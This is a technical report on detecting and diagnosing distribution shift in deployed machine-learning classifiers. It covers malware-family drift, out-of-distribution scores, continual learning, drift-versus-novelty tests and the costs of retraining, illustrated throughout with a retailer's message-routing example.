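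*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, with malware family names taken from antivirus labels. It has 213 families in 2013 and 1,380 over the whole period, so a family classifier trained on the 2013 apps would have no output for 85% of the families. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports 230 families in 2013 and 1,354 in total, which gives 83%. The two figures are not fully independent, because the datasets come from the same app repository and three researchers worked on both. The percentages count families, not apps, and some old families remain common. The family smsreg, present in 2013, still accounted for 5,069 of the 46,553 malicious apps from 2019.

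Haque and colleagues also trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The table shows the average results for a neural network. Its miss rate varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 21 points in the last period.

| Test apps | Malicious apps missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2016–2017 | 52.0% | 4.0% |
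| 2018–2025 | 64.4% | 1.1% |

A missing output cannot explain these failures. If a new family has features that no earlier app had, this is covariate shift, and the detector fails because it was never trained on such apps. If the family imitates benign apps, features that used to indicate a benign app now often indicate a malicious one, which is concept drift. Imitation is plausible here because the features come from an app's code and declared permissions, without running it. Haque and colleagues mention a trojan, SoumniBot, that disguises the file in which an app declares its components.

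These totals combine new and old families, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from new ones. Of the ten old families that appeared in every year up to 2024, most kept similar features, but three changed sharply. Haque and colleagues attribute the low rate of false alarms to steadier behaviour among benign apps. But Kamol and colleagues measured more change in the features of benign apps than in those of malware, so the detectors may instead have been insensitive to that change.

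The detector needs newly labelled apps but no new output. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that selects 400 apps a month for labelling and then retrains. Using only features from the code and permissions, it scored 95.9 out of 100 on apps from 2014 and 70.5 on those from 2018 to 2025. Detectors they trained on 2013 apps and never updated had F1 scores between 28 and 36 in the later period. Fresh labels seem to have helped a lot, though the methods also differ in other ways. The same monthly labels would do little for a family classifier unless the engineers also added outputs for the new families.

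### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The softmax outputs include no "none of these" option, so engineers can compute a separate score for each input and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. This is called out-of-distribution detection. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) groups the common scores into confidence, energy and distances between features. These scores work with an already trained network.

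The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of the outputs. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The subscriber's question about June has a value of 0.976, so this score would not detect it.

The *energy* score uses the sizes of the scores as well as their differences:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of −6.02, while scores of 1, −3 and −4 give −1.02, so energy separates two cases that have identical softmax probabilities. It still fails if a subscription message produces a billing score that is high in absolute terms.

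*Distance in feature space* compares an input's features with the average features of each known class, without using the outputs. Haque and colleagues adjust for how spread out each class is by subtracting the class's median distance from the input's distance and dividing by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much distances vary within the class. They count values above 3.5 as drifted. If billing messages have a median distance of 2.0 from their centre and a median absolute deviation of 0.3, a message at a distance of 3.2 scores 4, so the method does not accept it as a billing message.

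When applied to the ten long-lived malware families, the method flagged some apps in families the model already knew. A high score therefore indicates an unfamiliar input, which could belong to a new class or to a known class that has changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses two standard measures to evaluate such scores. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

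A detector is much less useful while the new class is rare, even if its error rates stay the same. For the retailer, a threshold that accepts 95% of messages of the old kinds rejects 475 of the 9,500. With an FPR95 of 40%, it also rejects 300 of the 500 subscription messages, so 39% of the 775 rejected messages concern subscriptions. In the first weeks after the launch, when there might be only 50 subscription messages, it would reject 30 of them along with about 498 others, so fewer than 6% of the rejected messages would come from the new class.

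### Limits on detecting unseen classes

Training data from the old classes contain no information about what the next class will look like. Unless a detector rejects every input, a new class could consist entirely of inputs it accepts, and the detector would miss all of it. Overlap between classes also limits detection. Half of the 200 identical refund requests come from subscribers, so any rule that treats identical texts alike makes 100 mistakes on them.

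*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves such limits mathematically. If the set of possible problems is unrestricted, no algorithm can learn to approach the lowest achievable risk on all of them. The same is true when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and in some settings even when they do not. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that several of these negative results become positive under a weaker requirement called non-uniform learnability, which does not demand one sample size that suffices for every case. It also gives algorithms for the learnable cases, but perfect detection remains impossible when the two distributions overlap.

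Detection in practice therefore assumes that new classes will produce unusual features or scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared methods on photographs and found that, with every method, the scores of unfamiliar and familiar images overlapped substantially. Images of butterflies and handwritten digits stood out more than flipped or partly blacked-out versions of the original photographs. A detector meant to find new classes doesn't need to flag flipped photographs, since flipping rarely changes what a photograph shows.

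*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* reports AUROC values of around 74 to 76% for most methods under moderate covariate shift and lower values under small shifts. Those tests contain no new classes, but they confirm that a score can miss a subtle change. Researchers often test how well image networks detect new classes with handwritten digits or pictures of textures, which look very different from ordinary photographs. Subscription messages resemble billing messages much more closely, so good results on such tests would be weak evidence about the retailer's case.

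The weakest results come from *MOOD* (2026), a comparison across 264 settings in which neural networks predict properties of materials. Every detector that used no labelled unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. When detectors could learn from such examples, AUROC came close to 1 in several settings. The networks predict numbers, so this is not a test of new classes, but it shows that features can contain the necessary information even when the usual scores do not reflect it. A few dozen confirmed subscription messages might therefore help the retailer more than a better score. *MOOD* also relates detection to the growth in prediction error, but this requires labels from the new data, so engineers cannot use it to determine in advance whether a detector will work.

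### From rejected messages to a candidate class

To find those first examples, the engineers can store rejected messages and run a clustering algorithm, which groups messages with similar features. A large group becomes a candidate class if its members lie closer to one another than to any known class. In the retailer's case, the 300 rejected subscription messages might form one or two dense groups, with most of the other 475 rejected messages scattered.

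Clustering cannot find a class that occurs only once. In the data that Kamol and colleagues collected for 2021, 19,626 of the 24,727 malicious apps were each the only member of their family that year. Clustering can also produce groups that are not new classes. For example, messages cut short by a software fault may form a very dense group, and so may billing messages that use a new phrase. Some stream-learning systems look for drift and new classes together, but a person still has to check what a group contains.

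If staff read 30 random messages from the largest group and nearly all concern subscriptions, the topic is real. Whether it is a class is then up to the company. It could decide that the billing team will handle subscriptions, in which case the label set is complete after all and the network's confident billing answers are correct. If it creates a fourth queue, the engineers have to rebuild the network, since the label set changes. (A network may also need rebuilding for other reasons, such as a missing input.)

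Staff then need a written rule for borderline cases, such as a subscriber who disputes a charge for an ordinary purchase. They should also check recent labels, because they had to put subscription messages in one of the other three queues before the fourth existed. The newest training examples may include hundreds of these messages labelled "billing".

The rejected messages are a convenient but biased source of examples, because they exclude the 200 subscription messages a week that look most like older messages. A random sample of 2,000 messages would include about 100 subscription messages, about 40 of which the detector would accept. Training on both sources would give the network many clear examples and some difficult ones.

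### Adding the class without losing the old ones

Adding an output for the new class requires only a small change to the network. If the second-to-last layer produces 768 features, the new output needs 768 weights and one constant, and the engineers can keep all the existing weights as a starting point. If they train only the new output, it can recognise subscription messages only as well as the existing features distinguish them from other messages. Training the whole network removes that limit but can damage what the network learned before.

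Training only on subscription messages shows the damage most clearly. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a score z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. Each training step therefore raises the subscription score and lowers the other three, with no billing, delivery or returns examples to offset the change. The loss is lowest when the network answers "subscription" to every message, which is correct for 5% of the traffic. Lesort and colleagues call this interference between new and earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

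Even mild forgetting can cancel the benefit. Suppose an update raises accuracy on subscription messages from zero to 90% but lowers it on the old queues from 95% to 90%. The network then sorts 450 of 500 subscription messages and 8,550 of 9,500 others correctly, for a total of 9,000, compared with 9,025 before the update.

Lesort and colleagues name three families of remedies. Replay mixes old examples, or artificial imitations of them, into the new training data. Regularisation methods penalise changes to the weights that matter most for the old classes. Dynamic architectures add new parameters for the new class and can leave the old ones fixed. Lesort and colleagues doubt that any single approach works well for every kind of drift.

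Replay is the obvious choice for a retailer that has kept its old messages. Using 9,500 old examples for every 500 subscription examples would match the new traffic, by the mixture formula above, and the engineers could also use these data to train from scratch. The other remedies matter more when privacy rules require the company to delete old messages, or when the network is too large to retrain often. Many research benchmarks make the problem artificially hard by showing each class once and never again. Lesort and colleagues consider this assumption rarely true in real applications. The retailer, for example, still receives billing messages every week.

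Sometimes, however, a network should forget old knowledge. Cossu and colleagues describe a trade-off between a model's ability to retain what it has learned (stability) and its ability to learn something new (plasticity). Continual-learning methods favour stability and assume that new data extend the old task without contradicting it, which is true of the subscription queue. But if the retailer moved refund delays from returns into their own queue, the network should forget the old rule for those messages, and replaying the old labels would reinforce it.

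Before replacing the old network, the engineers should test the new one on held-out messages from all four queues and compare its accuracy on each. If it sorts 95% of each queue correctly, overall accuracy returns to 95%. But if they checked only overall accuracy, they could miss a failure on the new queue, because a network that sorted 99% of the old messages and 19% of the subscription messages correctly would also reach 95%.

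## Telling the changes apart from monitoring data

When a monitor raises an alarm, the retailer's engineers need to know what kind of change caused it, because that determines whether they should reweight old messages, relabel them or add a fourth queue. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, point out that running a drift detector beside a novelty detector and seeing which one fires doesn't settle the cause, because both can react to either drift or novelty.

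The arrival of subscription messages changes the mix of texts, so a two-sample test or a novelty score can detect it. A surge in short messages can also trigger both, because short messages were rare in training and may have unusual features. Neither method detects the new routing policy for damaged parcels.

### Removing the most distant examples

Shang and colleagues use a single statistic to look for both changes. Their method works separately on the inputs that the network assigns to each class:

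1. Choose a hidden layer and average each neuron's activation over the training examples of the class.
2. Double the larger averages and leave the others as they are. The result is a fixed reference point.
3. Measure the distance from the reference point to the activations of each training example, and do the same for the new inputs.
4. Remove the largest fifth of the new distances, cut off the training distances at the same value, and compare the rest with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If they differ significantly, report concept drift and stop.
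5. Otherwise, run the test on all the distances. If they differ now, report novelty.

The method assumes that inputs from a new class lie furthest from the reference point, so removing them restores the old distribution, whereas drift moves the whole class. Suppose two neurons have average activations of 4 and 0.5 for billing messages. The reference point is then (8, 0.5), and a typical billing message is 4 away from it. A subscription message with activations of 2 and 3 is 6.5 away, so step 4 would probably remove it. But a subscription message with activations of 6 and 0.5 is only 2 away, closer than a typical billing message, so it would stay in.

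In the synthetic experiments, Shang and colleagues drew 15-dimensional data from normal distributions. They simulated drift by adding a small offset to every example, and novelty by adding a larger offset to 20% of the examples. Their method detected drift more often than four existing tests at every offset size, and usually detected novelty more often too. When they varied the number of dimensions, maximum mean discrepancy was better at detecting novelty. Their method was about 100 times faster than the others.

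They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They blurred the test images slightly to simulate concept drift, and added 20 to 40 images from classes left out of training to simulate novelty. The method again did relatively well on both. They report detection rates for each kind of change separately, but not how often the method mistook one for the other.

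A slightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the blur changes P(X) but not the correct answer. This is covariate shift, both as this report uses the term and under the formal definition that Shang and colleagues give, which requires P(X) to stay the same under concept drift. Their method uses only activations, so it cannot detect concept drift in that sense. It can distinguish a shift that affects most of a predicted class from one that affects only its outer part, which may still help an engineer decide which messages to read first. Because the method tests each predicted class separately, it is also fairly insensitive to a rise in returns, which changes the number of messages in each queue much more than their content.

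Another weakness is the cut-off, which Shang and colleagues recommend choosing according to the estimated share of novel examples. An engineer rarely knows that share. Suppose the network sends every subscription message to billing, and these messages lie further from the reference point than any others there. At 500 a week, they make up about 10% of the messages sent to billing, so removing the furthest fifth removes them all and the method can report novelty. Once they exceed about 11% of total traffic, they make up more than a fifth of the messages sent to billing, so some remain after the cut. The method may then report concept drift, although only the size of the new class has changed. A small increase in short messages could cause the opposite mistake.

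### Paired autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of change. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels and uses two autoencoders that start as identical copies.

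The first autoencoder detects drift. For each new batch of 200 examples, the method draws 30 reconstruction errors from the batch and 30 from earlier data, and tests whether the new ones are larger on average. It repeats this 15 times and reports drift if at least five of the tests are significant. It then trains the first autoencoder on the new batch, so that later comparisons use the new distribution as their baseline. The second autoencoder keeps its weights until someone confirms a new class. The method labels an example unknown if the second autoencoder's error on it is of a size that was rare in the first batch.

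Komorniczak tested this on 1,950 synthetic streams of 40,000 examples with 50 numeric features. Each stream began with two known classes, and three to nine others appeared later. The method ranked second on one measure of timing and third on another when compared with six other label-free drift detectors. It tied for first on how well the number of alarms matched the number of changes.

Its ability to recognise new classes depended on how far apart the classes were. The table shows the average results for streams with five new classes.

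| Class separation | Known examples accepted | New-class examples detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 81% | 42% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 73% |
| 3.0 | 84% | 92% |

On the average of these two rates, the method did about as well as ECSMiner, an older clustering method that had received labels for the first batch. Even with well-separated classes, it rejected 16% of known examples, which would be about 1,500 messages a week for the retailer.

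These experiments don't show that the method can tell a new class from a change in an old one. In the drift experiment, the arrival of a new class counted as a kind of drift, and the streams in the recognition experiment contained no other drift. If the inputs of a known class changed, the second autoencoder would probably reconstruct them badly too, and the method would label them unknown. Komorniczak notes that the streams contained only sudden drifts, and plans to study gradual and recurring ones.

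### Splitting a rise in errors into two parts

With some labels from the new period, engineers can measure how much of a rise in errors comes from the inputs and how much from P(Y|X). Let e_train(x) and e_use(x) be the network's error rates on input x under the old and new correct answers. Then

R_use − R_train = Σ [P_use(x) − P_train(x)] · e_train(x) + Σ P_use(x) · [e_use(x) − e_train(x)].

The first sum, the input part, is the rise in errors that the new inputs would have caused under the old answers. The second, the P(Y|X) part, is the further rise that the new answers cause on the new inputs. For the retailer, the first sum accounts for the whole 7.5-point rise after the surge in short messages, and the second accounts for the whole 7.6-point rise after the new policy.

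The formula requires e_train(x) for every new input, but nobody can measure it for inputs that never occurred in training. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new answers only on inputs that are common in both periods. They define a shared distribution,

S(x) ∝ P_train(x) · P_use(x) / [P_train(x) + P_use(x)],

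and divide the change in error into three parts: moving from the training inputs to the shared ones, changing P(Y|X) on the shared inputs, and moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. To estimate the shared distribution, they train a second classifier to predict which period an input comes from. Inputs that it cannot place confidently get the most weight.

For the surge in short messages, short messages make up about 9% of the shared distribution, compared with 4% of messages before the surge and 40% after. The error rate on the shared distribution is 6.0%, so the three parts are 1.0, 0 and 6.5 points. The large third part indicates that the network does badly on messages that were rare in training, which is a reason to label more of them. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

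They tested the method by using random forests, a type of tree-based model, to predict from census data whether people have jobs. They created each shift themselves, so they knew its cause.

| Training data | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education (used in Maryland) | P(Y\|X) | add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged up to 25 | inputs absent from training | collect data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
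| Too many people aged up to 25 | input frequencies | reweight the old data | 69% → 80% |

In the Maryland case, the engineers would not need new training data from that state. Education levels differ between the two states, and once the model received them as an input, West Virginia's data were enough.

How the loss splits depends on what one uses as X. Cai and colleagues also studied neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, they attributed most of the loss to a shift in its second-to-last-layer features. Another network had been trained to make the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. It lost less from feature shift but much more from a changed relation between features and labels, and overall it did no better. An engineer who monitors this network's activations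 could therefore see little change even when the network has a serious problem.

When old and new inputs do not overlap at all, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* uses optimal transport to pair old inputs with nearby new ones, then measures how much the labels differ within pairs. This gives a well-defined number, but two similar messages can belong in different queues under an unchanged policy, so some of the measured difference may not be concept drift.

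Average performance can also hide a large loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital readmission model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, a small overall drop that could be severe for some patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost more than a chosen amount of performance. It does this separately for changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X). If it finds such a group, it tests whether a change involving only a few variables can explain the loss.

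In the second stage, SHIFT flags an explanation when the test fails to reject it. With few labels, the test may also fail to reject a wrong explanation, so the flagged variables are only candidates. Singh and colleagues leave verifying the true cause to a human expert.

Simpler schemes attribute to concept drift any decline in performance that changes in the inputs don't explain. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) takes this approach to credit scoring. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to a decline in the model itself, which is consistent with concept drift. Recording faults or errors in the estimated weights could also contribute to the remainder, so it needs checking against labelled cases.

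A change in accuracy is even weaker evidence. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies the shifts in eight tasks using Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, label frequencies and the change in accuracy. By its definition, accuracy rose in all four tasks it classifies as having both covariate and concept shift. It classifies a task where accuracy fell by 8.7 points as mainly covariate shift. Because new inputs alone can raise or lower accuracy, these measurements cannot establish that P(Y|X) changed.

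### Betting against an unchanged rule

The methods above compare two fixed periods. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead updates its evidence after each new labelled example. It builds on conformal prediction, which measures how unusual an example is by comparing it with earlier ones.

For each new example, the method computes how wrong the network was, and then a p-value: the share of earlier examples on which it was at least as wrong. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The method bets against this. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each example by

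1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the bet gains when the p-value is small. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise the wealth to 1.4¹⁴, or about 111. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

A harmless change in the inputs would also disturb the p-values, so WATCH runs a second betting process that uses only the inputs. When this process detects a change, the main process starts weighting earlier examples by an estimate of P_use(x)/P_train(x), as importance weighting does. Its p-values then stay uniform under covariate shift if the estimate is accurate. WATCH classifies the change as a mild covariate shift if only the input process detects it, as a covariate shift too severe to adapt to if both processes do, and as concept drift if only the main process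 does.

Prinster and colleagues tested small neural networks on medical spending data and introduced a harmless shift after 500 examples. The unweighted method raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH, the weighted method, did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm at mild or medium corruption but did at severe corruption. They also simulated harmful concept drift on three tabular datasets. WATCH detected it after an average of 116 to 190 examples, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method with the same limit on false alarms. A different earlier method, with a looser limit, was about as fast on one dataset.

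These figures are numbers of labelled examples, so any delay in getting labels would further delay detection. The new policy might also take longer to detect than the drifts in these tests, because only 8% of the messages would give unusual p-values.

The diagnosis is reliable only if one thing changes at a time. If short messages surged in the week the new policy began, both processes could respond, and WATCH would attribute the whole change to the inputs. Subscription messages could produce the same reading. In both cases the alarm would be justified, but the engineers would still need to examine labelled messages to find the cause.

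### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually clear test of these monitors because its start date was known. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A neural network predicted which of 14 findings each image showed. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other conditions.

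The network's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. A test that combined image features with the network's outputs detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking overall performance is a poor way to detect a change in the data.

That does not mean that the change was harmless or that the network needed replacing. AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the images, so it would stay the same if a finding simply became more common. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in the patients could make such labels less accurate. COVID-19 was also not necessarily a new class for this network, because its outputs described lung findings that patients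 with the new disease could also have. A network that had to name the disease would have lacked an output for it.

They also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. It detected an increase in male patients only at 40%, and with 500 images it detected nothing. The retailer receives 4,000 messages in under three days, but a small clinic might need months to collect as many X-rays. Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automatic way to identify the cause of a detected change.

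A labelled sample can hide a drop in accuracy if its mix of inputs is fixed. Suppose the retailer's staff always label 16 short messages and 384 others, because short messages once made up 4% of traffic. After the surge, they would still find about 20 mistakes and report 95% accuracy, while the true figure was 87.5%. A fresh random sample would contain about 160 short messages and reveal the decline.

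More recent clinical work also tries to identify the cause of a shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) distinguishes between changes in how common a disease is, changes in the images, and mixtures of the two. It reports accurate results on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The distinction matters because corrections designed for a new scanner fail when the disease has become more common. However, the paper's categories do not include changes in the correct answer for a given image.

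*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for clinical AI, finds that earlier methods mostly address single aspects of the problem. It describes CheXstray, a system that merges scanner records, predicted probabilities and image features into one drift score. A merged score is convenient for raising an alarm, but engineers have to look at its components to find the cause. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording the inputs' characteristics when a hospital accepts a model, and then monitoring individual components of drift. Known causes of drift include new equipment, new imaging protocols and a different patient population.

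### An order of checks for the retailer

Engineers should start with the easiest checks, which look for software faults, because these faults can resemble almost any other cause. They can begin by comparing the stored original messages with what the network received, and they should also run the originals through the network again. If the results return to normal, the fault is in the data pipeline, and repairing it may be enough.

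Next, they can compare the inputs and the network's decisions with those from earlier weeks, both overall and within each predicted queue. A surge in short messages shows up as a change in message length, while a rise in returns shows up mainly in the decisions, with the network sending 39.5% of messages to returns instead of 21%.

Whatever these comparisons show, staff should use the current routing rules to label about 400 randomly chosen messages from the latest week. They need a "none of these" option for messages that may belong to a new class. The engineers can then calculate the error rate for each kind of message and compare it with the old rate.

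The fourth check is to read the rejected messages, which matters most when a new class is still rare. With only 50 subscription messages a week, a random sample of 400 messages from all traffic has a 13% chance of containing none. But subscription messages would make up about 6% of the rejected messages, more than ten times their share of all traffic.

Finally, the engineers can compare the results with the same weeks last year, using shares instead of counts in case the business has grown. Last January is a better reference for this January's returns than last October is. Jourdan's thesis, *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (2024), similarly proposes refining the reference data before running a two-sample test on data from factory machines, which are not independent draws from one distribution.

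The table gives the expected readings if only one thing has changed. In an ordinary week, labeling 400 randomly chosen messages would reveal about 20 mistakes, and the novelty detector would reject about 500 messages.

| Cause | Inputs and decisions | 400 random labels | Rejected messages | Same weeks last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that cuts messages short | many texts of identical length; originals intact | mistakes mostly on cut texts | many cut texts | no such texts |
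| More short messages | 40% short instead of 4% | 50 mistakes, 40 on short messages | perhaps more, but all fit a queue | fewer short messages |
| The January rise in returns | 39.5% sent to returns | 20 mistakes | about as many as usual | a similar rise |
| The new routing policy | no change | 50 mistakes, 32 on damaged parcels | no change | old policy in force |
| The subscription product | slightly different mix | 39 mistakes, 20 marked "none of these" | 775, of which 300 concern subscriptions | no such messages |

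These are averages, and a real sample would vary.

Without labels, two explanations are indistinguishable whenever they imply the same distribution of inputs. For the retailer, this applies to several pairs:

- The new routing policy and no change at all.
- A surge in short messages alone, and the same surge together with a new policy.
- More customers returning goods, and billing customers starting to write exactly as returns customers do.
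- Messages about a new product that need their own queue, and the same messages when the billing team is responsible for them.

The messages or the customers' order records can resolve the third pair if they show what each customer wanted. The other three pairs depend on the company's routing rules, so someone has to look up the current rules or ask the staff who apply them.

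## When retraining is worth its cost

Finding the cause of a change does not settle whether to retrain. Retraining uses computing time, and staff have to label examples, test the new network and release it. In some cases the old network's extra mistakes cost less than retraining would.

Suppose each misrouted message costs the retailer $2 in staff time and each retraining costs $5,000. The new policy on damaged parcels adds 760 mistakes a week, which lowers accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and costs $1,520 a week. If retraining on relabelled messages removed all these mistakes, it would pay for itself in about 3.3 weeks (5,000 / 1,520). But if the company planned to withdraw the policy after two weeks, the engineers should leave the network alone, because the mistakes would cost only $3,040.

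At the same prices, retraining is not always worth its cost. Retraining for the January rise in returns would produce 100 more correct decisions a week, worth $800 over four weeks, so it would lose $4,200. Misrouting the 500 subscription messages costs $1,000 a week, but a model retrained with the same three queues would still misroute all of them.

### Deciding when the evidence is uncertain

The engineers often don't know whether a shift has occurred. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treats the decision to retrain as a choice between two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a shift has occurred, c the cost of retraining, and b the cost of staleness, meaning everything the retailer would lose by keeping the old network after a shift.

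| | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | c | c |
| Keep the old network | 0 | b |

In this simple version, retraining costs c either way and removes the whole loss. Keeping the old network costs p·b on average. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

p > c / b.

The value of b depends on how long the old network would otherwise stay in use. If the retailer's next routine update is 13 weeks away, b is 13 × $1,520 = $19,760, and the threshold is 25%. The engineers should then retrain even if they think the policy probably hasn't changed. In Katz's own example, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This assumes the shift is certain; if its probability were 50%, the break-even point would be four days.

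Katz writes that retraining after a shift avoids "most" of the staleness cost, which implies that some of it remains. If retraining removes only a share f of the loss, its expected cost is c + p(1 − f)b, and the condition becomes

p > c / (f·b).

With f = 0.5, the retailer's threshold rises to 51%. With f = 0.25, it is 101%, so retraining would not be worth its cost even if the engineers were certain of the shift.

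The share f can easily be this small. Suppose the real cause is that outside sellers' share of damaged parcels has risen from 5% to 60%, and the messages don't mention the seller. The old network now gets about 480 of the 800 damaged-parcel messages wrong each week, compared with 40 before. A retrained network would still get 320 wrong, removing 160 of the 440 extra mistakes, so f is 0.36. The saving over 13 weeks would be $4,160, which is less than the price of retraining.

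Katz suggests a check that takes little compute and also gives some idea of f. Engineers fit a small shadow model to recent data and compare it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does much better, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs, the labels or the software that delivers them.

The probability p is not the p-value of a drift test. Say that routing policies change in one week out of 50, and that a weekly test detects 90% of changes and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. After an alarm, the probability of a real change is

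(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%,

which is barely above the threshold. Katz recommends starting from a higher probability around product launches, price changes and new policies. If the engineers know that managers are revising the routing rules and put the starting probability at 50%, the same alarm raises it to 95%. They also need the probability of a shift that retraining would fix, which a two-sample test on the inputs cannot provide.

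The rule also leaves out the option to wait. At p = 30%, retraining now costs $5,000 and keeping the network for 13 weeks costs $5,928 on average, so under the rule the engineers would retrain. But they could instead label 400 random messages and decide a week later. They would expect about 20 mistakes without a change and 50 with one, so the sample would usually show whether there had been a change. If it always did, they would pay for a week of mistakes and a retraining only in the 30% of cases with a real change, for an average of 0.3 × ($1,520 + $5,000) = $1,956. Even if the labels took four weeks to arrive, waiting would cost only $3,324 on average.

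Katz's article is useful for making the costs explicit, though its examples are invented and it includes no tests on data. Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. For the retailer, that moves the threshold from 25% to 51% or 13%. An engineer who puts the probability of a shift at 90% would make the same decision at all three thresholds. At 30%, the decision depends on which threshold is right, so the engineer needs better cost estimates or more labels.

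### A series of decisions

A company that uses a network for years faces this choice repeatedly, and each retraining reduces what the next one can gain. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into T steps. At each step, new labelled data arrive and the company may retrain at cost c. The model in use then makes N predictions, and every mistake costs e. Let pe(i, t) be the error rate at step t of a model trained at step i, let r(t) be the latest training step up to t, and let R be the number of retrains. The total cost is

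C = eN · [αR + Σ_t pe(r(t), t)], with α = c / (eN).

The ratio α expresses the cost of retraining as an error rate. For the retailer, α is 5,000 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.25, so one retraining costs as much as misrouting a quarter of a week's messages.

Suppose the damaged-parcel policy takes effect at the start of a 26-week period, and retraining restores 95% accuracy at once. If the engineers never retrain, the bracket is 26 × 0.126 = 3.28 and the total cost is $65,520. Retraining once, in the first week, reduces the bracket to 0.25 + 26 × 0.05 = 1.55 and the total cost to $31,000. Retraining every week would cost $156,000, because the other 25 retrains would add to the cost without improving accuracy.

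Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrains the cheapest schedule can contain. It depends on L, the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained at consecutive steps. If R* is the best number of retrains, then

R* ≤ T − √(α / L).

The proof compares the best schedule that has r + 1 retrains with the same schedule without its last retrain. Without that retrain, an older model serves the remaining steps, of which there are at most T − r. This model is at most T − r steps older than the one it replaces, so its error rate is at most L(T − r) higher. The extra retrain therefore saves at most L(T − r)². Once this bound falls below α, further retrains cost more than they save.

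With L = 0.01 and T = 26, the limit for the retailer is 26 − √25 = 21 retrains, which would cost $105,000. To see how loose this limit is, suppose a freshly trained network has a 5% error rate, which rises by one percentage point each week. The table omits the 5% common to every schedule and shows retrains spaced as evenly as possible.

| Retrains in 26 weeks | Cost of retraining | Cost of staleness | Total |
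|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $70,200 | $70,200 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $33,800 | $38,800 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $21,600 | $31,600 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $15,600 | $30,600 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| 21 | $105,000 | $1,000 | $106,000 |

Three retrains give the lowest total cost, and 21 would cost more than never retraining. If the error rate rises steadily by v each week, as it does here, retraining every g weeks costs α/g a week, and the model's age adds about vg/2 to the average error rate. The sum is smallest at g = √(2α/v), which is about seven weeks here. Two or four retrains cost less than 5% more than three, so the exact number matters little.

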